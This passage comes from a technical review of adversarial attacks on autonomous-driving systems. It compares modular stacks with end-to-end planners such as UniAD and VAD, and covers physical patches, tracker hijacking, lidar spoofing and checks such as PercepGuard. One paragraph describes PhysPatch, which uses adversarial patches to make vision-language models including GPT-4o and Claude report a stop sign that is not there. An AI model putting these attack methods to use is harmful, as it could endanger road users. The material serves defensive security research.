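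PhySense contains steps with no usable gradient, so Yu and colleagues attacked it with a genetic search, which keeps and recombines the most successful patterns. One strategy disrupted the texture and behaviour analysis, and 12% of the resulting patterns got past the check at least once. A second used only the final outputs of the detector and the check, and reached 7%. A third targeted the check's reliance on earlier frames and failed. They acknowledge that more computing time could produce stronger attacks. The 12% figure is better read as a lower bound on the attack success rate, because designers' own adaptive tests have often proved too weak in image classification.

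Man and colleagues tested attacks on the road with a 40-inch screen mounted on a vehicle and with a projector. PercepGuard caught every optimised patch that misled the detector. It missed only two of the 45 attacks, both of which used ordinary pictures of people, shown while both vehicles moved at 2 mph. Cost also limits attackers, as they estimate that a screen large enough for the 60-pixel attack would cost about $40,000. A printed poster of that size would be far cheaper, but it can show only one pattern, and their attack optimises a separate pattern for each video frame.

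Attackers can pass some checks with little extra effort, particularly checks that depend on features they can alter through the same image. They have more trouble when a check uses independent evidence they do not control, such as the victim's speedometer or the laser points behind a fake car. A modular stack can use such evidence easily, but other designs can use it too.

### Reading boxes out of an end-to-end planner

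Direct policies have no boxes or tracks to test, so a developer has to check the plan itself, run a separate object detector alongside the policy, or train an attack detector such as the one proposed in *AD²*. The object detector would allow the same checks as in a modular stack, but it would require building much of a modular perception system.

Modular end-to-end planners already produce readable intermediate outputs. UniAD and VAD can decode their query features into boxes, map elements and predicted movements. PercepGuard needs only an object's class and its sequence of boxes, so a developer could apply it to these outputs, adding a simple tracker if the planner lacks one. CARLO would also need lidar, which neither planner uses in its standard form. The third premise is therefore false as a claim about every end-to-end policy.

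A network could also learn the physical rule, instead of a separate check applying it afterwards. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* redesigns two lidar detectors by adding a network that scores each point from the sensor's viewpoint, where a hidden car and the object in front of it lie side by side. The detector receives these scores along with the points. With this design, the spoofing attack succeeded less than 4.5% of the time, about half the rate with CARLO, and accuracy on normal scenes fell slightly.

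But the network didn't learn the rule unaided. Two existing designs took the sensor's view as an additional input but relied mainly on their other inputs, and the attack worked on them as well as on the original detector. Training two detectors on scenes with fake cars lowered the attack's success rate only from 84% to 70% for one and from 88% to 80% for the other, and both became much worse at finding cars that were hard to see. These results are for detectors, not driving policies, but they suggest that a network trained end to end won't necessarily learn a physical check just because the data would allow it.

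### When the boxes are right and the plan is wrong

In a modular stack, an attack on the sensors can't change the path if it leaves the boxes, tracks, predictions and map unchanged. UniAD and VAD don't guarantee this, even when their boxes are perfect, because they plan mainly from the query features. UniAD is a partial exception because it also adjusts its path to avoid areas it has decoded as occupied.

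As a toy example, suppose the query feature for the pedestrian has only two numbers, q₁ = 3 and q₂ = 2. The decoder calculates her distance as 10 × q₁, or 30 metres. The planner calculates the car's deceleration as 2 × q₂, or 4 metres per second squared, which stops a car travelling at 14 metres a second in about 25 metres. If an attack lowers q₂ to 0.5 and leaves q₁ alone, the box still shows a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, but the car brakes at only 1 metre per second squared and is still doing about 12 metres a second when it reaches her.

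Real query features give an attacker far more ways to change the planned path without changing the decoded box. Let q be the feature, D the decoder and P the planner, so that the box is D(q) and the path is P(q). A small change Δ in q changes the box by about J_D Δ and the path by about J_P Δ, where J_D and J_P are the matrices of partial derivatives of D and P at q. If q has 256 numbers and the decoder produces 20, at least 236 independent directions of change leave the decoded output unchanged, to a first approximation. An attacker can use any of these directions that affects the path.

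Whether an attacker can use such a direction is a separate question. The attacker changes pixels, and the pixels may not be able to push q₂ without also pushing q₁. Joint training might also lead the planner to depend mostly on the same directions as the decoder, since an object's position matters for both. A direct test would look for the pixel change δ that moves the path furthest while keeping the decoded outputs almost fixed:

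maximise ‖P(x + δ) − P(x)‖ subject to ‖D(x + δ) − D(x)‖ ≤ ε

where P and D now stand for the whole calculation from the image x to the path and to the decoded outputs. If the limit on D barely weakens the attack, checks on the boxes alone offer little protection. It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment on a driving planner, and without it the decoded boxes are weak evidence that the plan is sound.

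PARA-Drive, a planner that Weng and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024, separates the two even further. It runs perception, prediction and planning in parallel on a shared set of features that represent the scene from above. The planner does not use the boxes or predictions as inputs, so the car could drive without computing them. They may still help an engineer see what information the shared features contain.

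The boxes can still help catch an attack even if the planner never uses them. In the toy example, the decoded output shows a pedestrian entering the lane, but the plan barely slows the car. A program that compares the two would catch the attack. To evade it, the attacker would have to falsify the box as well or choose a harmful plan that doesn't conflict with the decoded scene, which might include a needless stop on an empty motorway. Changing both outputs at once may be easy, because they share most of the network. A box from a separate detector with its own sensor would be harder to falsify.

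### Checking what a model writes

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take in images and produce text. These models can explain a manoeuvre, for example by writing that a pedestrian is entering the lane and the car should stop. This gives engineers another readable output to check, even when the model doesn't output bounding boxes.

Attackers can change the text too. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) placed adversarial patches in 992 images from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives, and tried to make general-purpose models describe a stop sign that wasn't there. Without access to the target models' weights, they optimised each patch on substitute image networks until the altered scene produced features similar to those of a picture with a stop sign. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with GPT-4o, 26.1% with GPT-4.1 and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet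 4, all older models now. The researchers left out specialised driving models such as DriveLM, which they considered too closely fitted to particular datasets, and they scored the models' text without a car acting on it.

A system can check whether the model's text agrees with its planned path. This would catch a model that outputs "stop for the pedestrian" but plans to accelerate. An attack like PhysPatch could still get through, though, because a model that reports a false stop sign can produce a sensible explanation and a matching plan to stop. Comparing the text with a map could show that no stop sign is recorded there.

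A model's explanations and planned paths could agree on almost every ordinary drive and still disagree under attack, as the boxes and the braking did in the toy example. The model might learn to produce both from the same images without using one to produce the other. Engineers could test for this by editing the explanation before the model plans, for instance by deleting the pedestrian from it, and seeing whether the path changes.

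## Whether joint training carries an attack through to the planned path

In the toy example, the attacker weakened the braking without changing the pedestrian's box. One of the main arguments against end-to-end driving is that this kind of attack is possible in general. If every step from the pixels to the path has a usable gradient, an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the car's deceleration and alter the frame so that the car brakes less. Someone attacking separate modules would more often try to make the detector miss the pedestrian, and would then depend on the tracker and planner not compensating for the missed detection.

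The argument usually adds that errors grow from stage to stage. In the notation that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, stage i of a planner computes

Qᵢ = Mᵢ(Qᵢ₋₁)

where Q₀ is the set of camera images, the last Q is the planned path, and each M is a stage such as tracking or motion prediction. With n stages, a small change δ in the images changes the path by about

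Jₙ × … × J₂ × J₁ × δ

where Jᵢ is the matrix of partial derivatives of stage i. If five stages each enlarged a disturbance by half, it would come out 7.6 times as large as it went in. If each stage shrank it by 30%, only 17% would be left. Both are possible, so researchers have to measure whether errors compound.

Attackers can compute a gradient from the planned path back to the pixels even if engineers trained the stages separately, provided the stages exchange continuous features rather than thresholded boxes. Joint training changes only the weights. It might make the path more sensitive to the pixels, because it tunes the early stages to whatever helps the planner, or less sensitive, because the planner trains on the early stages' real mistakes and can learn to allow for them.

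### Painted lines and faint noise against direct policies

The earliest experiments attacked direct policies, which have no internal stages, so an error cannot grow from one stage to the next. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor, Garimella and colleagues painted black lines on a simulated road in CARLA and searched for positions and angles that made the car crash. Their main target was an imitation-learned policy that turned a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command into steering, throttle and brake. They chose routes that the policy normally drove with very few infractions.

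The attack didn't use gradients. Once the car reacts to a line, every later camera frame changes, so each pattern needed its own simulated drive of 20 to 40 seconds. An optimiser tried 400 random patterns and used the results to choose 600 more. Because a crash either happens or doesn't, the optimiser needed a substitute goal. On right-hand bends, pushing the summed steering angles as far as possible to one side produced collisions in 9.5% of the 600 optimised drives, compared with 95.2% when the goal was to make the steering in each frame differ as much as possible from a normal drive.

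With that second goal, the car left its lane almost as reliably on left-hand bends but never collided. On straight roads it entered the opposite lane in 77.3% of drives and collided in 7.5%. These figures come from a search that kept returning to whatever had worked, so they don't measure the chance that a given line on a given road causes a crash.

Boloor and colleagues also looked for the parts of the image that produced the network's strongest internal responses. On a normal right-hand bend, these parts followed the curve of the double yellow line, and the policy steered right. With the attack's painted lines in view, it steered slightly left, and the responses resembled those in a left-hand bend, where the kerb dominates. They suspect that the network responded to the painted lines as it would to a kerb. In a separate experiment, they tried to divert the car onto another route without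 causing any infraction. They succeeded in 25.9% of attempts to make a car that should turn right go straight, and in none of the attempts to make a car that should go straight turn left.

This is good evidence that crude marks can make a direct policy crash in simulation. It only weakly supports the gradient argument, because the search used only the car's behaviour, so anyone could run it on a modular stack too.

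In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) used the gradient of the driving commands with respect to the pixels to attack three imitation-learned policies: CILR and CILRS, both from 2019, and MotionTransformer, from 2022. For each of 14 short clips, they computed one faint pattern and added it to every frame to try to make the policy steer right and accelerate. They gave more weight to whichever goal was lagging.

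| Policy | Clips | Largest pixel change | Mean steering error | Mean speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 7 simulated | 2 of 255 | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h |
| CILR | 7 simulated | 2 of 255 | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | 7 real | 5 of 255 | 3.5° | 11.0 km/h |

A simpler, one-step gradient attack on CILRS changed the steering by 1.0° on average, even though it could use a new pattern for every frame. MotionTransformer also receives images of how the pixels move between frames, which the attack left unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a reason for MotionTransformer's smaller errors, but the clips and the pixel limit also differed.

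All these errors come from recorded video, so no car acted on the altered commands. The researchers also tested each pattern on the same 15 to 66 frames they used to compute it, which made the test easier. Patterns computed on CILRS worked poorly on CILR, although CILRS is the same design with an added speed prediction, so an attacker without the target model's weights could not count on results like those in the table.

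### Noise on UniAD's cameras and inside its network

UniAD has the internal stages that direct policies lack. It combines its camera images into a top-down grid of features. A tracking stage produces a query feature for each road user, and a mapping stage does the same for lanes, crossings and the drivable area. The motion stage uses both to predict where each road user will go. It also produces a feature for the car's own intended movement, which the planner turns into a path. Another stage predicts which areas around the car will be occupied, and UniAD uses this prediction to correct the finished path. In the pedestrian scene, the pedestrian's query feature would pass from tracking to the motion stage, which would predict her step into the lane and adjust the feature for the car's own movement.

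VAD performs tasks similar to UniAD's but describes the scene with vectors, so a lane edge, for example, is a line of points rather than a strip of marked cells in a grid. VAD's stages are less clearly separated than UniAD's.

Wang and colleagues attacked UniAD on the validation split of nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives. They changed each pixel by at most 8, took ten gradient steps, and measured planning error over the next three seconds. The collision rate in the table is the share of planned paths that would have hit something in the recording. Tracking recall is the share of real road users that UniAD finds and follows.

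| Attack on UniAD | Tracking recall | Planning error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.449 | 1.09 m | 0.32% |
| One universal noise pattern | 0.095 | 1.31 m | 0.45% |
| New noise for each image | 0.051 | 2.90 m | 2.27% |
| Noise in the images and in the internal features | 0.051 | 5.37 m | 4.33% |

The attacker in the last row alters the features that UniAD's stages pass to each other while the car is driving. Someone who can do that already has access to the car's computer and could change the brake command instead. The row therefore doesn't show what an attacker could do through a camera or with a patch.

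Adding noise computed separately for each camera image makes UniAD's planning error 2.7 times as large, so an attacker who has the model's weights and controls every pixel can clearly move its planned path. The universal pattern, which is the same for every image, added only 22 centimetres to the error.

Wang and colleagues' results fit poorly with their explanation that the severe planning errors come from errors accumulating from stage to stage. The universal pattern cut tracking recall by almost four fifths, but the planning error rose by only 20%. A broader tracking score fell less than recall, from 0.367 to 0.231. If errors compounded on the way to the planner, losing most of the tracked road users should have damaged the path more.

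Tracking recall was 0.051 under both of the two strongest attacks, but the planning error was almost 2.5 metres greater under one than the other. That extra error may come mainly from noise added close to the planner, including to the feature for the car's own movement, rather than from perception errors that grew as they passed through the modules. Adding noise at one link between modules at a time, with clean images, would help separate these explanations.

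### The same attacks on UniAD and VAD

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, by much of the same group at Beihang University, attacks both planners, mainly to test a defence called MA²T. This defence trains a planner on attacked images and on noise in its internal features. The table gives the planning error of the undefended planners. PGD (projected gradient descent) is the method of repeated small steps described at the start, and AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks.

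| Attack | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 m | 0.73 m |
| One gradient step | 2.18 m | 0.96 m |
| PGD, five steps | 2.43 m | 0.93 m |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 m | 1.35 m |
| Noise computed on the other planner | 2.12 m | 0.76 m |

Under PGD, UniAD's error more than doubled, while VAD's rose by 27%. Both planners are jointly trained, so joint training alone can't explain how far an attack moves the path. The researchers suggest that VAD's vectorised design may make it more resilient.

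Some of VAD's apparent resilience probably comes from a weak attack. Five steps should do at least as much damage as one step within the same pixel limit, but on VAD they did slightly less. AutoAttack tripled the increase, from 0.20 to 0.62 metres. UniAD's increase under AutoAttack was still larger, at 1.47 metres, though the gap between the two planners narrowed.

Noise computed on VAD raised UniAD's error to 2.12 metres, which was most of the increase achieved by an attacker with UniAD's own weights. This counts against the argument about gradients, because much of the damage evidently didn't require the gradient from UniAD's planned path back to its input pixels. UniAD may respond badly to many kinds of noise. Noise computed on UniAD raised VAD's error by only three centimetres.

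Another experiment in the same paper supports the argument better. It compared three ways of choosing noise for the internal features, with the same limit and the same five steps. The first chose the noise at each link to increase the errors of the nearest stage, the second chose all the noise to increase the combined errors of every stage, and the third chose all of it to increase the error in the path. The third did the most damage and the first did the least. On undefended UniAD, the path-directed attack produced a planning error of about six metres, judging by the reported improvement from the defence. So targeting the path does help an attacker, at least one who can alter the internal features. But the attack needs only a gradient through the stages, which the attacker would have even if engineers had trained the stages separately.

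The researchers also single out the link between tracking and motion prediction as UniAD's most important and fragile one. They base this on retraining UniAD with noise on some links and not others, 20 times for each setting, rather than on attacking the link. Training noise on this link improved robustness the most. The ranking doesn't look secure, because another set of results in the paper shows a slightly higher error when the link to the planner got no training noise (2.13 metres) than when the tracking link got none (2.11). And when the researchers froze the weights of one stage during the defence training, freezing the tracking stage made little difference, whereas freezing the planner hurt most.

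The PGD attack lowers the defended VAD planner's error from 1.08 metres on clean images to 0.89 metres. An attacker could get 1.08 metres by leaving the images unchanged, so either the attack failed to find harmful noise or the clean figure is wrong. With noise computed on UniAD, the defended planner's error is 0.72 metres, about the same as the undefended VAD's error on clean images. The researchers attribute the defended planner's higher clean error to the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but that doesn't explain why noise would lower it again. These figures shouldn't count as evidence that VAD can be defended, and they cast some doubt on the other VAD results.

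### Planners that hardly need their cameras

A planner can also resist noise in its images because it makes little use of them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that this is a serious problem on nuScenes. The car drives straight in 73.9% of the data, so keeping the current speed and direction is often close to what the human driver did. They compared versions of UniAD and VAD that received the car's speed and other ego status at different points, using the same scoring code for all of them.

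| Where ego status enters | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.03 m | 1.25 m |
| The view from above | 0.66 m | 0.72 m |
| The view from above and the planner | 0.46 m | 0.37 m |

A small network that received only ego status and a driving command, with no camera input, scored 0.35 metres, which would have matched or beaten every version in the table.

Li and colleagues then disturbed the inputs of a VAD planner. Corrupted images badly damaged its perception, but the planned path became only slightly worse and sometimes improved. With blank images, perception failed completely, but the planning results barely changed. When they set the speed reading to 100 metres a second, however, VAD planned extremely impractical paths.

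A camera attack on that version of VAD would probably not raise the average planning error much, however well the pattern was optimised, since removing the whole image didn't. The planner would look robust to the attack, but that robustness would not protect the pedestrian in the pedestrian scene, where the car might drive on at 50 km/h with or without an attack.

Reliance on ego status may explain part of VAD's small increase in error under PGD, but it is hard to say how much. The blank-image result is for the version of VAD whose planner receives ego status directly. The VAD in the MA²T experiments had a clean error of 0.73 metres, which suggests it was the version that uses ego status only in its bird's-eye-view representation. That version probably depends more on its cameras. The official UniAD uses ego status in the same place, so ego status doesn't obviously account for the difference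 between the two planners.

Li and colleagues scored both planners the same way and measured errors of 0.66 metres for the official UniAD and 0.72 for the corresponding VAD, which makes UniAD slightly better. MA²T reports errors without an attack of 1.08 metres for UniAD and 0.73 for VAD. MA²T may have kept each planner's own way of averaging the error, in which case a one-metre increase in UniAD's score isn't comparable to a one-metre increase in VAD's.

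Planning error, an average distance in metres, also misses some failures that cameras help prevent. Li and colleagues checked how often planned paths crossed the edge of the road. The rate was 2.93% for the network without cameras and 1.59% for the UniAD version that gave ego status to the planner. An attack could remove the cameras' benefit and still look minor in an open-loop test.

### When the car acts on the plan

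Closed-loop tests make it harder for a planner to score well by continuing straight ahead. *MA²T* reports one in CARLA, using universal noise prepared from CARLA images without access to the target's weights. Its metric is a driving score, which in CARLA is usually the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. *AD²*, which tests other end-to-end agents in CARLA, lists penalties of 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. With those penalties, a car that finished 80% of its route and did each once would score 80 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 34.

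| Planner | Score without attack | Score under attack | Emergency braking without attack | Emergency braking under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 39.4 | 37.9 | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| VAD | 37.7 | 25.6 | 14.5% | 0% |

VAD's planning had been much steadier than UniAD's on recorded data, but under attack its driving score fell by a third, while UniAD's barely changed. VAD also failed every emergency-braking test under attack.

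The two settings used different attacks, so the reversal doesn't prove that open-loop results are misleading. Universal noise was weak against UniAD on recorded data as well. The planners also drove badly without any attack, succeeding about one time in seven in emergency braking, so an attack could not make them much worse. The defended VAD's score under attack is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 35.39 in one place and 26.87 in another.

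Tests without attacks also give reason to distrust planning error. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that recreates real traffic in simulation, tested five end-to-end planners. VAD had lower open-loop error than UniAD, but UniAD drove best of the five in closed-loop tests, with a success rate of 47%. The planner with the highest open-loop error did drive worst.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) found a clearer mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop results in two newer planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. The paper uses scenes in which another vehicle drives dangerously, such as by braking hard in front of the car. Training on one set of scenes, not aimed at either planner, gave both their lowest open-loop planning error in dangerous scenes. But DiffusionDrive trained on that set collided in 38.8% of closed-loop runs, compared with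 37.5% before the extra training.

Scenes that the researchers optimised against each planner's output worked much better as training data. Training on them reduced DiffusionDrive's collision rate to 19.2% and SparseDrive's from 28.0% to 12.2%. This fits the idea that optimising against a planner's output finds the failures that matter, although the optimisation changed the traffic rather than the pixels.

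*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) also uses hostile traffic in its closed-loop experiment on UniAD and VAD. Both planners coped with ordinary traffic in an example scene, but their scores dropped notably when the surrounding cars drove aggressively. This is a weakness in driving skill that a modular stack could share. Camera-input attacks target newer planners too. *Off the Rails* (2026), for example, uses a printed patch to attack DiffusionDrive.

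Like the MA²T experiments, the module-wise noise experiment had no separately trained copy of the planner for comparison. Per-image noise gave UniAD a planning error of 2.90 metres, but the same network trained one stage at a time might have had a lower or higher error under that attack.

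## How much a modular stack filters out before the car acts

In UniAD, learned features carry an attack's effects from stage to stage. A modular stack has hand-written rules between some of its stages, so a detection error often has to last for several frames before the planner reacts to it. The tracker usually ignores a new object until the detector has found it several times, and it keeps a known object for a while after the detector loses it. Engineers wrote these rules to handle ordinary detection errors, but an attacker has to get past them too.

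In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how much this helps when someone tampers with a stop sign. They printed full-size signs with patterns from three published methods (RP2, SIB and FTE), each optimised to make a particular detector miss the sign. They filmed the signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres, divided that range into nine bands, and calculated how often the detector found the sign in each.

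They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign. Its software combined a planner from Apollo, standard steering and speed controllers, and a tracker with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts where each object should be in the next frame and corrects the prediction with the new detection. The simulator supplied the sign's true position, and the researchers deleted the sign from frames at random, at the rate they had measured on film for that distance. They ran each attack ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

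| Detector | Attack | Average rate of hiding the sign | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | RP2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | SIB | 53.1% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | FTE | 53.3% | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | FTE | 41.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 5.2% | 0% |

Most of the attacks did well at the component level, but all of them failed at the system level because of the distances at which they worked. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop under hard braking. SIB hid the sign from YOLO v3 at long range, but between 20 and 15 metres the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames. At 20 frames a second, the car covers those five metres in about seven frames. If the frames are independent, the chance of at least three detections in a row is about 97%. The tracker therefore registered the sign in time, and the car stopped.

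The hiding rates also overstate the attacks' effect. The 71.2% for RP2 is an unweighted average over nine distance bands, and in the five furthest, YOLO v2 can't detect even a clean sign. A clean sign would have a hiding rate of 66% by the same calculation, so RP2 added only about five percentage points. For YOLO v5, the rate would be 26% for a clean sign, compared with 41% under attack.

The zeros are also uncertain, since ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. The result for YOLO v2 at 35 mph is hard to believe, because the car needs about 20 metres to stop from that speed and YOLO v2 never detected the clean sign from further away than that. A later set of results in the same paper should cover every speed at which the car always stopped for a clean sign, but it leaves out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph.

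### Three detections in 22 frames

A small calculation shows how a tracker can defeat an attack that fools the detector most of the time. The numbers here are illustrative. A car at 30 mph moves 0.67 metres between frames if its camera records 20 frames a second, so it captures about 22 frames in the last 15 metres before it has to brake. Suppose the attack hides the sign in 71% of frames, which leaves a probability of 0.29 that the detector finds it in any one frame. Suppose also that the tracker accepts the sign after three detections. If the frames are independent, the chance of at least three detections is

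1 − 0.71²² − 22 × 0.29 × 0.71²¹ − 231 × 0.29² × 0.71²⁰ ≈ 97%

The car stops almost every time even though the attacker fools the detector in most frames, but this result assumes that any three detections are enough and that the frames are independent. Many trackers require consecutive detections. Apollo's settings require four in a row, and those of Autoware, another open-source modular stack, require three. The frames aren't independent either, because successive images of a sign look almost the same, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, the pattern works in every frame of the approach or in none.

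| Assumption | Chance that the tracker accepts the sign |
|---|---|
| Independent frames, any three detections | 97% |
| Independent frames, three detections in a row | 31% |
| All 22 frames succeed or fail together | 29% |

All three rows have the same 29% per-frame detection rate, so that rate alone is a poor predictor of whether the car will stop. The simulation drew each frame independently within a distance band, so it may have underestimated attacks that work over many consecutive frames.

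The attacker can also choose where the pattern works. Suppose a second pattern hides the sign in all 22 frames before the braking point and in none of the 22 frames after it. A component-level test would rank this pattern below the first because it hides the sign in only half the frames. But the car would run the stop line every time, because the tracker would not accept the sign until it was too late to brake.

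### Attacks designed around the braking point

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks along these lines. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns over many image sizes of the sign, giving each size equal weight. A moving car doesn't see each size equally often. A sign of width L at distance D has a width in the image of

s = L × f / D

where f is the focal length of the camera. If the car moves at a steady speed v and records η frames a second, the number of frames per pixel of growth is

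η × L × f / (v × s²)

Halving the sign's size in the image therefore quadruples the number of frames, so the sign appears small for most of the car's approach. The first change was to weight the sizes by these frame counts. The second was to focus on distances between the furthest point at which the detector can find a clean sign and the last point at which the car can still stop.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
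|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Weighting the sizes alone raised them by only 20 points, and restricting the distances alone raised them by 28. Within the critical distances, the three original attacks hid the sign 27% to 34% of the time, compared with 57% to 85% for the redesigned versions.

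Slower cars were harder to attack. At 25 mph the braking distance is only about 10 metres, so the pattern has to keep working when the sign is close and large. Against YOLO v5, the redesigned pattern hid the sign in 4% of frames between 15 and 10 metres, and it caused no violations at 25 mph. The researchers got the 10% in the table after adding a term to the optimisation that favours smoother patterns.

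The redesigned attacks still require white-box access to the detector but little extra knowledge. An attacker could estimate a car's braking distance from its speed, and the researchers chose the range conservatively because an attacker may not know the tracker's exact settings. With YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the same stack had a measured fragility of zero against one attack and 100 percentage points against another. Testing only the original attacks would have made the modular stack look almost invulnerable.

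Even the original attacks sometimes succeed. The researchers varied the tracker's settings and the braking strength for FTE on YOLO v5 at 35 mph. With hard braking (6 m/s²), the original attack never caused a violation. With gentler braking (3.4 m/s²), the car needs about 36 metres to stop, and at that distance the attack hides the sign almost completely. One tracker setting then led to a 50% violation rate. Across all six combinations, the violation rate averaged 18% for the original attack and 98% for the redesigned one.

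The filter was also much weaker for pedestrians. In simulation, collisions occurred in an average of 47% of runs with a published T-shirt pattern, and in 82% after the pattern was redesigned. The paper gives no collision rate for the same pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so it is unclear how much of the 47% was due to the pattern.

### Sign memory in commercial cars

Some cars on sale have a stronger filter than a tracker. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models on the roof of a car park, using full-size signs with printed patches meant to stop the cars from recognising them. They had no access to the carmakers' software, so they computed the patches using public detectors.

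Researchers tried 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and public detector, running each three times. The attack never worked in 28 of them. It worked every time in the other two, both on the same car's stop sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

The researchers suspected that the cars were storing the signs they detected, so they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only when they passed the spot. An ordinary tracker would typically have dropped it within three seconds. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach.

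If the attack works independently in each of m periods with probability f, it hides the sign throughout with probability fᵐ. An attacker who wants the car to register a fake sign needs only one success, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. With f = 0.5 and five periods, hiding the sign succeeds 3% of the time, while faking a sign succeeds 97% of the time.

The researchers applied a version of this formula to attack rates they had measured on public detectors. RP2's white-box success at hiding a stop sign fell from 57% to 7%. SIB patterns transferred to other detectors hid a stop sign in 12% of cases and made a fake one appear in 64%. Memory may therefore shift the danger from missed signs to needless stops.

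Memory doesn't fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars, because the one car without it was never fooled and the only car that was fooled had it. The patches may have transferred badly. The detectors also had many more chances to find the sign than they would at normal speeds, since the cars drove at only 5 mph and took about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign, compared with under four seconds at 30 mph. The researchers judged success by whether the sign appeared on the car's display and didn't check whether the car would have braked.

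Sign memory doesn't require a modular design. A developer could add a separate sign detector with the same memory to an end-to-end car, and a policy that takes earlier frames as input might learn something similar.

### Hijacking a track

A tracker's rules can also help an attacker. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), the tracker creates a track after six consecutive detections and deletes it after 60 consecutive misses, a recommended setting for video at 30 frames a second. An attacker who only hides a car from the detector would have to keep it hidden for two seconds before the tracker deleted its track. Jia and colleagues put the required success rate at over 98% of frames, which no published attack had come close to.

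Their alternative, tracker hijacking, moves the car's box instead of just removing it. A pattern on the back of the car ahead makes the detector lose the true box and report a similar one slightly to the side. The false box still overlaps the tracker's prediction, so the tracker matches it to the same car and estimates that the car is moving sideways. A jump of 20 pixels between frames, for example, implies a speed of 600 pixels a second. When the attack ends, the detector finds the real car again, but the track keeps drifting. If the track has moved far enough away, the tracker can't match the two and treats the real car as a new object.

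The false track can then survive for up to 60 frames, while the tracker takes six frames to create a new track for the real car. These rules are meant to protect the stack against brief errors, but here they prolong the effect of a brief error. In 20 recorded clips, the attack needed two to three frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded almost every time, compared with at most about 25% for an attack that only hid the car. A single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the tracker gave new detections.

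These percentages measure how often the tracker lost the real object, and no car acted on the result. The researchers also edited the patches into the video digitally and chose the 20 clips by hand. The attack's two uses would probably have different consequences. If a parked car seems to drift into the road, the false track could last two seconds and cause an emergency stop. If the car ahead seems to drift away, it is missing for only 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels less than three metres. This could cause a crash in close traffic, but with a normal gap the car would usually have time to react.

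### Objects that both sensors miss

Tracking can't help with an object that the detector never finds, because there is no track to preserve. For example, Cao and colleagues designed a traffic cone for Apollo that both networks missed in every frame as the car approached at 30 km/h, so the tracker's tolerance for brief misses made no difference.

The attack didn't depend on one exact position. In tests on recorded scenes, the cone went undetected more than 95% of the time across distances from 5 to 35 metres. It also worked about 75% of the time against fusion systems other than the one it was designed for. The physical evidence is more limited. An older Apollo lidar network missed a full-size printed cube with an optimised shape in 107 of 108 frames. But the researchers never drove a real car at these objects, and they tested camera and lidar together only on a miniature road, where both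 missed a small cone at 18 of 20 positions.

Fusion still makes attacks harder. Stickers barely affect lidar, and laser attacks on lidar hadn't been shown to fool camera networks, so Cao and colleagues had to change the object's shape to affect both. When they replaced their gradient method with a genetic search, which doesn't need the stack's weights, the success rate was only 9%, even after 2,000 attempts per scene. An attacker without the weights may therefore find this attack difficult, unless an object designed for another system also works on this one.

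Few researchers have tested fusion in this way. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and found that most targeted a single sensor, with little testing on real roads. They describe a common fusion rule that matches a bounding box from the camera with one from the lidar if the two overlap enough. An attacker who made a false object appear at the same spot in both sensors would satisfy this rule, and the sensors' agreement would then count as evidence that the object was real. Khan and colleagues simulated such an attack with an infrared laser and false lidar points, but haven't shown it on a vehicle.

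### When the fallback is wrong too

Lane centring has another safeguard that an attack can exploit. OpenPilot's network outputs the lane lines, a confidence score for each, and a suggested driving path. The planner takes a weighted average of the lines and the path. The car keeps to the middle of the lane when confidence in the lines is high and relies more on the suggested path when it is low, which makes sense when lane markings are worn or missing.

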